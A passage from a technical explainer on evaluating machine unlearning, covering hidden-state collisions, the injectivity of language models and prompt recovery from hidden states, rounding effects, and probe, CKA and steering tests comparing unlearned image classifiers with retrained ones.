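The tracing method of Benfenati and Marta has to recalculate these directions after each step because they usually change. Take the function $f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + y$, whose equivalence classes are parabolas. At the point $(1, 1)$, the output is 1.5, and the direction that leaves it unchanged is $(1, -1)$. A step of 0.1 in $x$ along this direction reaches $(1.1,\,0.9)$, which is slightly off the parabola and has an output of 1.505. After ten such steps, with the direction recalculated each time, the output is 1.55. Twenty steps of half the length cover the same distance in $x$ with half the error, but take twice as long.

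The computing time for each step grows with the cube of the number of input values. Benfenati and colleagues needed 339 seconds on average to take 1,000 steps from one digit in a small vision transformer. Random trial and error produced up to 36,000 pictures in the same time, but on average only 19 of them had more than minimal variation in brightness. A path can also leave the permitted range of pixel values, and forcing it back may take it out of the equivalence class. The original theory did not cover ReLU, a very common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) extends the method to layers that are smooth only in pieces, and adds random walks through classes with many dimensions.

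### Searching for a deleted class

Suppose an engineer has trained an image classifier to forget trucks, and a tester finds a patch of noise with nearly the same late-stage features as a photograph of a truck. The match means that the later stages treat the two images almost alike, but it is not evidence that the classifier has forgotten trucks. Trucks were one of the 16 categories in the metamer experiments, where networks that had not unlearned anything recognized trucks well and classified the matching noise as a truck too.

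If ordinary photographs of a truck and a bird have the same features, that is better evidence of unlearning, since later layers cannot tell them apart. This doesn't hold for pictures constructed by a search, because Jacobsen and colleagues could give a picture of one thing the class scores of another even in a classifier that worked well.

A failed search is even weaker evidence, because gradient descent can get stuck for reasons unrelated to the information stored in the network. Feather and colleagues had trouble matching activations immediately after a ReLU, because noise sets many of them to zero, which leaves the search no gradient to follow. They had to alter the gradient at that point. When they added a strong preference for smooth pictures, only 2 of 400 metamers for one early stage passed their checks, although the network was the same. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried a cruder way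 of building their pairs, rounding fractional patterns to whole pixel values, which failed in all 72 attempts.

The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that moves as far from the reference picture as it can, and it finds pictures much farther away than metamers are. Xu and colleagues searched for graphs with different links but matching activations. Their search returned graphs almost identical to the originals, on which only about 80% of the labels agreed. They took this to suggest that no such matches exist for the two designs they tested, but their search may equally have failed to find them.

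In special cases, researchers can prove that certain collisions are impossible. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing set-ups, found that 17 allow collisions constructed by their method, and proved that the other three do not. The proof does not cover pairs constructed in other ways. No comparable proof is available for a deep network's response to every possible picture of a truck.

A tester can check which matches are new. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, compare two models this way. They look for small edits to a text, such as a synonym or a scrambled word, that barely change the first model's output, then count how often the second model's prediction also stays the same. They choose the edits from lists because gradient descent is impractical on words. The result depends on which model comes first, so the measure can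 show whether a modified model has become insensitive to something the original still responds to.

For the deleted class, the tester would search for pairs $(x_i, x_i')$ that match in the unlearned network and then run the same pairs through the network as it was before unlearning. With $h^{\text{before}}$ for the original network's features at the same layer and $\tau$ for the tolerance, the share of new matches among $n$ pairs is

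$$N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\lVert h^{\text{before}}(x_i) - h^{\text{before}}(x_i')\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{before}}(x_i)\rVert} > \tau\right].$$

If the original network already matched 90 of 100 truck pairs, unlearning can account for at most ten.

A high share of new matches can mislead too. Metamers seldom carry over from one network to another, so any further training might create new matches, even training unrelated to trucks. The tester should therefore repeat the search for a class the network was supposed to keep, such as cars. If 80% of the matches are new for trucks and 75% for cars, the edit has disturbed the features in general. If the figures are 80% and 10%, it has merged the features of truck pictures in particular, though earlier layers may still separate them. Both comparisons require a copy of the network from before unlearning, so that the tester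 can distinguish the effects of unlearning from insensitivity the network already had.

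## Language models almost never give two prompts the same hidden state

A search can adjust a picture by tiny amounts until its features match those of another picture, but it can't adjust text this way because a prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Models also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Each prompt's hidden state is a point in a continuous space, often with thousands of dimensions. If finitely many points are scattered at random in such a space, almost certainly no two coincide.

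Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the same is true of the hidden states of ordinary language models. A map is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same representation. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the top layer's hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. After any fixed number $T$ of training steps, with probability one,

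$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the maximum length. This also rules out full matches at lower layers, which would carry through to the top.

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. It assumes that training starts from random weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and uses gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is *real-analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, as is true of polynomials and exponentials. ReLU isn't real-analytic because it has a corner at zero, but Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all use smooth alternatives.

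### The proof in three steps

The first step is to fix two prompts and treat the weights as the variable. A transformer is a finite chain of real-analytic operations, so the hidden state depends on the weights in a real-analytic way. The same is true of the squared distance between the two hidden states,

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide.

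The second step uses the fact that a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which means a set with no volume. For example, $(w_1 - 2w_2)^2$ is zero only along a line, which has no area, so a randomly chosen point in the plane has probability zero of lying on it. ReLU, which is not real-analytic, is zero for every negative number.

To show that $D$ is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the layers, so that the final state is the last token's vector plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least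 one pair the same hidden state still has zero volume.

The third step is to show that training does not move the weights into this set. A gradient step maps $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. In principle, such a step could map a whole region of weights onto a set with no volume. For example, with a single weight $w$, the loss $L = w^2$ and a step size of 0.5, every starting value moves to $w - 0.5 \cdot 2w = 0$. A smooth map can do this only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it scales small volumes, is zero. For a transformer, this determinant is a real-analytic function of the weights and is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, even if the training batches are chosen adversarially.

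*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result from hidden states to next-token probabilities. In theory, even two questions that a model answers with the same refusal produce slightly different probabilities.

Real computers do not meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. They store each weight with limited precision, so the weights can take only finitely many values, and a finite set has no volume either. The theorem therefore cannot rule out collisions in a model on real hardware, and researchers have to look for them.

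### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all, and counted two states as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart. They found no collisions in any model or layer tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. They report 1.274 for that last layer in another experiment. Both last-layer figures are more than half a million times the threshold.

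Random prompts are rarely similar, so this search could have missed the most likely collisions. The researchers therefore took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each one with every token in the vocabulary. For the small model Gemma 3-1B, this gives over 34 billion pairs per prompt and more than 343 billion in all. They again found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected in larger models were nearly identical pieces of code that typically differed only in blank lines at the end.

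They also tried prompts that should all produce the same next word, by putting 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", but in Llama-3.1-8B no two final states were closer than 6.2. The model's states therefore retained differences that had no effect on its answer.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

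If every prompt has its own hidden states, the prompt should be recoverable from them. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Each hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so SIPIT starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then keeps that token and does the same at the second position, and so on to the end of the prompt.

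For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, even though there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on the small model GPT-2 with 100 prompts, some of them random strings of tokens, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

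Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published code on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered all of them exactly. Their own method chooses each token only at the end of the search for that position. It recovered 66.9% of prompts at first, and 97.5% when they allowed more steps and checked more candidates. Its errors were mostly common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. The wrong tokens produced clearly different states, so the errors were search failures rather than collisions. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger when the recovered text contained an error than when it was correct.

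SIPIT can also fail when no prompt produces the state it is given. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), researchers altered hidden states directly to steer a model's behaviour. SIPIT then failed at the first token for every model and prompt tested, because the altered states were far from those of any natural input.

### Why an exact test fails every model

The theorem probably extends to most unlearning, although this is an inference and not a published result. Like ordinary training, gradient ascent on the forget set is a series of smooth steps, with or without a second term for the retain set. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the unlearning loss, a step scales small volumes of weight space by $\det(I - \eta H)$. At any setting of the weights, this is a polynomial in $\eta$ that equals 1 when $\eta = 0$, so it is zero for at most finitely many step sizes.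 For almost any step size, the step does not collapse a region of weights to zero volume, so the argument from ordinary training still applies.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves a more general version that covers any updates that do not squash volume in this way. He excludes hard projections, capped weights or gradients, and low-precision training. Engineers commonly cap gradients and use low precision when they train large models, so for those models the evidence comes mainly from the searches.

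An exact collision test therefore gives the same result for nearly every language model. The original model, the unlearned model and the never-trained reference all have no collisions, and neither does a model with random weights, which knows nothing. All four would fail a test that requires true and false sentences about Stuart McDonald to collide as evidence that the model has forgotten his post.

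Some edits can create exact collisions. An engineer could give two tokens the same vector, so that prompts differing only in those tokens would collide at every layer. But the later layers would still hold whatever they had learned about the difference, and an attacker could restore the old vector. Some unlearning methods use projections that delete chosen directions from the hidden states, which makes two states identical if they differ only in those directions. Since different prompts usually differ in other directions too, a projection makes collisions possible but not necessarily common. Rounding the hidden states can also create collisions.

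### Why mutual information does not rescue the test

Testers can't replace exact matches with a measure of how much information the hidden states contain about the answers. The hospital model that kept only the patients' identities got the maximum score on this measure, although its weights held no allergy records. The theorem implies that the same happens in almost every language model. The hidden state determines the prompt, so if the prompt determines the answer, the score is the same for a model that has memorized the answers, one that has never seen them, and one with random weights.

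Someone could extract this information by using SIPIT to recover the question from the hidden state, then looking up the answer in the hospital's files. This would give the right answer every time, but the only information taken from the model would be the patient's name, which the tester had supplied.

A useful measure therefore has to limit what a probe or other decoder can use besides the hidden states, for example by testing a probe only on patients whose records were not used to train it.

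### How much disturbance the states can take

Another way to limit a reader is to limit its precision. A reader that cannot detect differences below a certain size cannot distinguish two states in a near-collision. For a finite set of prompts $S$, von Strauss defines the *margin* at a layer as the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts:

$$m = \min_{s \neq s' \in S} \lVert h(s) - h(s')\rVert.$$

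If every state moves by less than $m/2$, no two can become equal. Two states that are 0.620 apart can meet only if they move a total of at least 0.620, for example 0.310 each toward the midpoint. They could meet this way, so $m/2$ is the largest limit that guarantees they stay distinct.

The same reasoning gives a safe limit for rounding. If rounding moves each number in a state to the nearest point on a grid with spacing $\delta$, no number moves by more than $\delta/2$. A state with $d$ numbers therefore moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, which is less than $m/2$ if

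$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Each Llama-3.1-8B hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so with a margin of 0.620, the grid spacing must be below $0.620/64 \approx 0.0097$ to rule out collisions. A coarser grid won't necessarily cause collisions, because the numbers rarely all move by the maximum amount in the worst direction.

von Strauss tested this on the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. He recorded the last-token states of a large set of prompts and rounded them afterwards. With 8 bits per number there were no collisions. With 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers.

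The number of bits matters so much because a few large values determine the spacing of the whole grid. If the largest absolute value in a layer is $R$, the spacing with $b$ bits is $2R/(2^b - 1)$. With $R = 1$, that is about 0.008 for 8 bits, just inside the safe limit above, and 0.133 for 4 bits, far outside it. At 4 bits, every number between about −0.067 and 0.067 becomes zero, and any difference that depends on those numbers disappears. Von Strauss notes that choosing the grid more carefully could reduce the damage.

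### Rounding the weights has a different effect

When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distance at the last layer rose from 1.274 to 2.281. This is compatible with von Strauss's result because he rounded the hidden states, not the weights.

Rounding a model's states merges any that round to the same value, whereas rounding its weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its states in fine detail. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, 0.34, turns the inputs 1.00 and 1.02 into the states 0.3400 and 0.3468. Rounding these states to one decimal place makes both 0.3. Rounding the weight to 0.3 instead gives the states 0.300 and 0.306, which still differ.

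SIPIT also worked on models with 4-bit weights. In tests on 50 prompts for each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it recovered every token after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position on average. Rounding weights could still cause a collision by making two tokens' vectors identical, but the searches showed no sign of this.

A model with 4-bit weights can still distinguish between prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found that rounding the weights can even bring back supposedly forgotten text. Collisions in rounded states are weak evidence of forgetting, because von Strauss found them in a model that had not unlearned anything, and the full-precision states he rounded were all different.

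### Long, repetitive prompts

Before the injectivity theorem, Barbero, Banino and colleagues showed in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) that different prompts can have almost the same final state. They compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If information about position fades with distance, their last-token states become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow.

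This happens because attention computes weighted averages. Suppose a model averages the digits of a zero followed by 50 ones, with equal weights, which gives $50/51 \approx 0.98039$. With 51 ones, the average is $51/52 \approx 0.98077$. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, both values round to 0.98047, so the rounded average no longer shows how many ones there were.

Barbero and colleagues found that in the language model Gemma 7B, the difference between the hidden states came close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct. They also gave Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits.

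Later work gives rates for this effect. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that if two inputs end in the same token, their final states differ by at most a constant divided by the length of the text they share. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) derives a tight bound on the effect of changing one token, using the fact that each attention weight at position $j$ is at most a constant divided by $j$.

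None of this contradicts the theorem, because with infinite precision and a fixed maximum length, the differences may be tiny but are not zero. Ordinary long prompts also differ in many tokens at once. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between prompts grew with length at first and then levelled off. But von Strauss found that the distance per changed token on the hardest pairs tends to shrink as prompts get longer.

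Two long prompts that differ in one name may have nearly identical hidden states in any model, so a model could pass an unlearning test without having unlearned anything about either person. Testers should therefore use short prompts, or compare each pair with another pair of the same length about something the model was supposed to retain.

### Setting a tolerance

Any test based on near-collisions needs a tolerance, and a single fixed value does not work even across the layers of one model. In von Strauss's experiments on Llama, some pairs of prompts had hidden states within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but none did from the middle layers on. Most of this difference arises because the numbers in the states grow with depth. Dividing the distances by the average length of the state vectors gives a roughly constant margin across layers. The same correction is needed after unlearning,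 because an edit that halved every number in a layer would halve all the distances without making any prompts harder to tell apart.

Even a single prompt's hidden state varies with how a computer calculates it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) traces part of this variation to the order of addition. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two fours first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Processing several prompts together can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the result for each prompt.

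In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through the small model TinyLlama in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Near the top of the network, the two hidden states for the same prompt were about 1 apart on average. That is more than the 0.620 between the two closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, although distances in different models are only roughly comparable. The gap was about 1% of the length of the state vectors. Running prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time produced a gap of similar size.

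A tester can make repeated runs identical by fixing the format and the group size. But the measured distance between two prompts may then partly reflect rounding errors, and an attacker could run the model with more precision. Small gaps can also affect the output. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's output head turned a gap of 0.92 between hidden states into a gap of 4.63 between the lists of scores for possible next tokens. When the two highest scores are nearly tied, a small change can alter which token is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

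The variation between runs therefore sets a lower limit for the tolerance, and there seems to be room above it. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, even the most crowded 1% of prompts were about 20% of the average vector length away from their nearest neighbours, or slightly less. But that range is wide enough for the choice of tolerance to decide the result. Suppose an unlearned model gives the sentences naming McDonald as treasurer and as chief whip states that are 5% apart. The model passes with a tolerance of 10%, because the states count as a near-collision, but fails with a tolerance of 2%. The tester needs to know how far apart the states for the same sentences are in a never-trained reference. If that distance is also about 5%, it probably reflects only the different wording, and neither result shows whether the model still stores McDonald's post.

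## Forgotten image classes compared with models that never saw them

A small image classifier can be retrained quickly, unlike a large language model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. They trained ten networks without one of the classes in just under an hour on one graphics processor. Retraining time rises quickly with scale. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and a single retraining took more than three days.

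In *class unlearning*, a researcher deletes a whole class, such as trucks, from a trained classifier. A network trained without trucks never predicts "truck", and many unlearning methods also bring the accuracy on trucks to zero. Any remaining difference between the unlearned network and the one trained without trucks is in their features.

### Zero accuracy with the features intact

The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. It scores class $k$ by taking the dot product of $w_k$ and the image's features and adding a constant, and the network predicts the highest-scoring class. Late in training, the features and weight vectors tend to form a pattern called *neural collapse*. The features of all truck images gather around their mean $\mu_{\text{truck}}$, the class means lie as far apart as possible, and each weight vector points toward the mean of its own class.

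An unlearning method can then bring the accuracy on trucks to zero by turning $w_{\text{truck}}$ away from $\mu_{\text{truck}}$, without moving any features. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, call this *feature-classifier misalignment*. They analyse gradient ascent on the forgotten class combined with ordinary training on the others, and prove that if the features stay fixed, the best weights satisfy

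$$w_{\text{truck}} = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\text{truck}}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With three classes, the means lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If $\mu_{\text{truck}} = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the new truck vector is $(-0.9, 0)$ and a typical truck gets a truck score of −0.9. The original cat vector, $(-0.5, 0.87)$, gives the same picture a higher score of −0.5, so the network classifies it as "cat" or the third class, even though its features are still at $(1, 0)$.

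Gao and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. After unlearning, the weight vectors of the retained classes still pointed toward their class means, while the forgotten class's vector did not. They then ran seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 with every layer frozen except the last. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0.01% or less with every method, and accuracy on the other nine stayed between 93.1% and 94.5%, close to the original 94.0%. One method, which only continues training on the other nine classes, left 48% accuracy on the forgotten class when all layers could change, but none when only the last layer could.

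### Probing a network that never saw the class

Gao and colleagues tested what the features still contain by keeping them fixed and training a linear probe, in effect a new last layer, on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives the probe's average accuracy on the forgotten class when the researchers deleted one class at a time. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

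| Network | How it unlearns | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It does not | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| SalUn | Trains on wrong labels, changing only the weights that matter most for the class | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Random labels | Trains on wrong labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with artificial noise, then repairs the rest | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to differ from the original on the forgotten class only | 74.8% | 72.4% |
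| NegGrad+ | Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the rest | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| SVD | Suppresses feature directions specific to the class | 61.8% | 67.0% |
| Retrained | Never saw the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |

A probe can pick out trucks from the features of a network that has never seen one, probably because the network learned about wheels and straight edges from cars and other objects. Without the last row for comparison, every method in the table would look like a failure. On CIFAR-100, the retrained networks scored above the original, but only five classes were deleted and scores varied widely between them, so the difference may be chance.

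Pretraining makes the effect stronger. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A probe recognized the missing class 97.7% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the model fine-tuned on all ten. On this measure, perfect unlearning would be almost indistinguishable from no unlearning.

The tester also can't withhold the answers from the probe, as with patient C in the hospital example, because a probe can't learn which pictures are trucks without seeing some labelled ones. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence that knowledge survived only where it exceeds the accuracy on retrained networks. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy is 15 points higher than on retrained networks after unlearning with random labels or SalUn, but lower after SCRUB, NegGrad+ or SVD.

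Gao and colleagues propose preventing the last layer's weight vectors from turning away from the class features. At the start of each round of training, they set each vector to the current mean of its class's features, centred and scaled to length one, and hold it there while the other layers change. Training can then lower the accuracy on trucks only by changing the features.

This makes unlearning much harder. With random labels, the network still named the supposedly forgotten CIFAR-10 class 81% of the time, and the probe reached 86%, still above the retrained network's 77%. UNSIR did far better, with 13% accuracy on the forgotten class, 31% for the probe and 92% accuracy on the other classes. But 31% is far below the score of a network that never saw the class. Jeon and colleagues call this *over-unlearning*, and their Information Difference Index is designed to detect it:

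$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\big]}.$$

Here $Z_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $Y$ records whether a picture belongs to the forgotten class. The index is 1 for the original network, 0 for one that matches retraining, and negative for one whose features reveal less about the class than a retrained network's do. The information has to be estimated with a decoder of limited capacity, because if every picture had a distinct hidden state, the exact values would be the same for the original, unlearned and retrained networks.

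Over-unlearning fails the definition of exact unlearning, but it could still suit a developer whose aim is to remove an ability.

### Ten retrained networks as a yardstick

A probe looks only for a way to separate one class from the others. Yong and colleagues compared whole arrangements of features. They could not simply subtract one network's features from another's, because two networks trained from different random starts may use different coordinates for the same pattern. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, avoids the problem by comparing which pictures each network treats as similar. For $n$ pictures, let $X$ be a table of one network's features with a row for each picture, after subtracting the average row, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. Then

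$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of two pictures' features, and CKA is the cosine between two networks' tables of these products. Suppose each of three pictures has a single feature. One network gives them the values 1, 1 and −2, so the first two pictures are alike. Another gives them 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third are alike. The CKA between these networks is $(1 - 2 - 2)^2/(6 \times 6) = 0.25$. A third network with the values −2, −2 and 4 groups the pictures as the first network does, and the CKA between those two is 1.

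Yong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured CKA on the features just below the last layer. They compared each network with the ten retrained networks and averaged the CKA values. They did the same for an eleventh retrained network, held out from the ten. Every network below except the original had an accuracy of 0.02% or less on the forgotten class.

| Network | CKA on forgotten class | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | Epochs to relearn the class | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
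|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) | – |

Even networks retrained without the forgotten class reach a CKA of only 0.800 with one another, because they arrange a class they have never seen somewhat differently. SSD, which weakens the weights most important to that class, produces a network hardly closer to the retrained ones than the original is. SCRUB produces one that is farther from them than the original, even though the original has not unlearned anything. Most of the difference between the original and retrained networks arises late in the network. In the first three of the four blocks,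 their CKA is already about 0.9.

The ten retrained networks form 45 pairs, whose CKA values show how much retraining varies by chance. Yong and colleagues resampled the ten networks 10,000 times, each time building a reference interval from the pairs and checking whether the tested network's value fell outside it. They recorded a detected mismatch if it did so in at least 95% of resamples, no sign of a mismatch if it did so in 5% or less, and an inconclusive result otherwise. The interval for CKA on the forgotten class was 0.777 to 0.836. The held-out network's value fell outside in 0.09% of resamples, and the values for all seven unlearning methods tested fell outside in every resample.

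Yong and colleagues applied the same rule to five other measures, including the direction in which unlearning moves the average features. On the forgotten class, SCRUB moved the average features in almost the same direction as retraining, with a cosine of 0.925. On the retained classes, the cosine was −0.280, and the shift was more than four times as large as retraining's. Across the six measures, the rule detected a mismatch in 40 of 42 cases and was inconclusive in the other two. They treat a score inside the interval only as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a network has forgotten.

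The relearning test fine-tuned each network on five pictures of the forgotten class until it recognized at least 90% of new ones. Seven of the ten retrained networks also reached 90%, so reaching it is little evidence that a network had retained anything about the class. SSD and POUR-D reached it sooner and kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes, which suggests that they had retained something. SCRUB's fast recovery is much weaker evidence because its accuracy on the other classes was zero, and a network can pass this test by assigning every picture to the forgotten class.

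The measures rank the methods differently. SCRUB nearly matches retraining on probe accuracy but is far from it on CKA. POUR-P, a version of POUR that changes only the features just below the last layer, has one of the highest CKA scores, 0.627, and the highest probe accuracy of any unlearned network, 83.4%. A probe needs only one direction that separates the class from the others, and that direction can survive when most similarities between pictures change or disappear when they hardly change.

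Reference scores from one experiment do not apply to another. The probe scored 45% on Yong and colleagues' retrained networks and 77% on those of Gao and colleagues, although both groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Yong and colleagues started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, used different training settings, and reported the result for one forgotten class instead of an average over all ten. SSD's score of 70% is well above 45% but below 77%. A tester therefore has to train the reference networks with the same recipe as the network being tested.

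### Restoring a class from the original network

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to bring a deleted class back by changing hidden states while the network runs. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. The target was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The procedure has four steps:

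1. Find the 20 features whose activity best predicts the class, here birds. Switching them off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.
2. Run the same picture of a bird through the original model and the unlearned one.
3. Move each of the 20 features in the unlearned model toward its value in the original, multiplied by a factor of ten: $\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + 10\,(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}})$.
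4. Pass the altered state through the remaining layers and see whether the model answers "bird".

Eight of the 12 methods tested could be brought above 80% accuracy at one or more of the three layers examined. The same eight also exceeded 80% on a second dataset, where the deleted class was gas pumps. The random-labels method went from 0% to 100% accuracy on birds. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class.

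One of the eight, however, is retraining. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model without birds, and steering raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 96% and 100%. They attribute this to features learned in pretraining, which is plausible, but the steering itself may also be responsible. If a feature is 0.2 in the unlearned model and 1.0 in the original, step 3 sets it to 8.2, far above its value in either model. The extra signal comes from a model that can classify birds, so a restored answer does not show that the unlearned model still contained that knowledge.

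Failing to restore the class is ambiguous too. EU-K, which resets some layers, stayed at 0% throughout, and Jang and colleagues count this as true deletion. But resetting layers can destroy the network's ability to use a restored feature. In that case the earlier layers could still contain the class, as in the hospital model with a zeroed output head. Jang and colleagues also warn that the features depend on the autoencoder's settings, and that autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

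### When merged features are a sign of damage

None of the retrained networks in these experiments makes the forgotten class indistinguishable from the others. Giving trucks and birds identical hidden states is therefore the wrong target if the aim is to match a network that never saw trucks. Kim and colleagues found that merging classes in this way can be a sign that unlearning has wrecked the network.

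Their retrained ImageNet network still grouped pictures of the 100 removed classes into separate clusters. Three unlearning methods scattered those pictures among the other classes, which might look like thorough forgetting. But the same networks had lost most of their ability to recognize anything:

| Network | Accuracy on removed classes | Accuracy on retained classes | CKA with retrained network |
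|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 0.08 |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.06 |
| SalUn | 10.4% | 19.7% | 0.10 |

The CKA column comes from Office-Home, a separate image collection, so the damage extended beyond ImageNet. A test that counted near-collisions only between removed and retained classes could rank these three networks highest. Repeating the count among the retained classes would expose the problem, because those classes merge too. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the damage to objectives with no upper limit. Gradient ascent, for example, can keep raising the loss long after the network has stopped recognizing the class.

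Methods that avoided this damage had the opposite problem: their features stayed closer to the original network's than to the retrained one's. That comparison is difficult because the original and retrained networks were themselves very similar, with a CKA of 0.88. When researchers delete classes at random, similar classes usually remain, so a network trained without one breed of dog still learns the features of dogs from the other breeds.

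Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to a second dataset, such as bird photographs, and compared features on that dataset. With fewer similar classes to learn from, the retrained network differed more from the original. As they raised the number of removed classes from 100 to 300, two of the best methods still scored well on output tests, but their features matched the retrained network's less and less. Removing related classes together is thus a stricter test than removing the same number at random.

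### The same weights from different data

All these comparisons assume that resembling a retrained network is evidence of removal. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) object in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different data can produce the same weights. Training usually uses small batches, and each step depends only on the average of the changes produced by the pictures in a batch. If two pictures produce changes of 1 and 3 to some weight, the average is 2, and two other pictures that each produce a change of 2 have the same effect.

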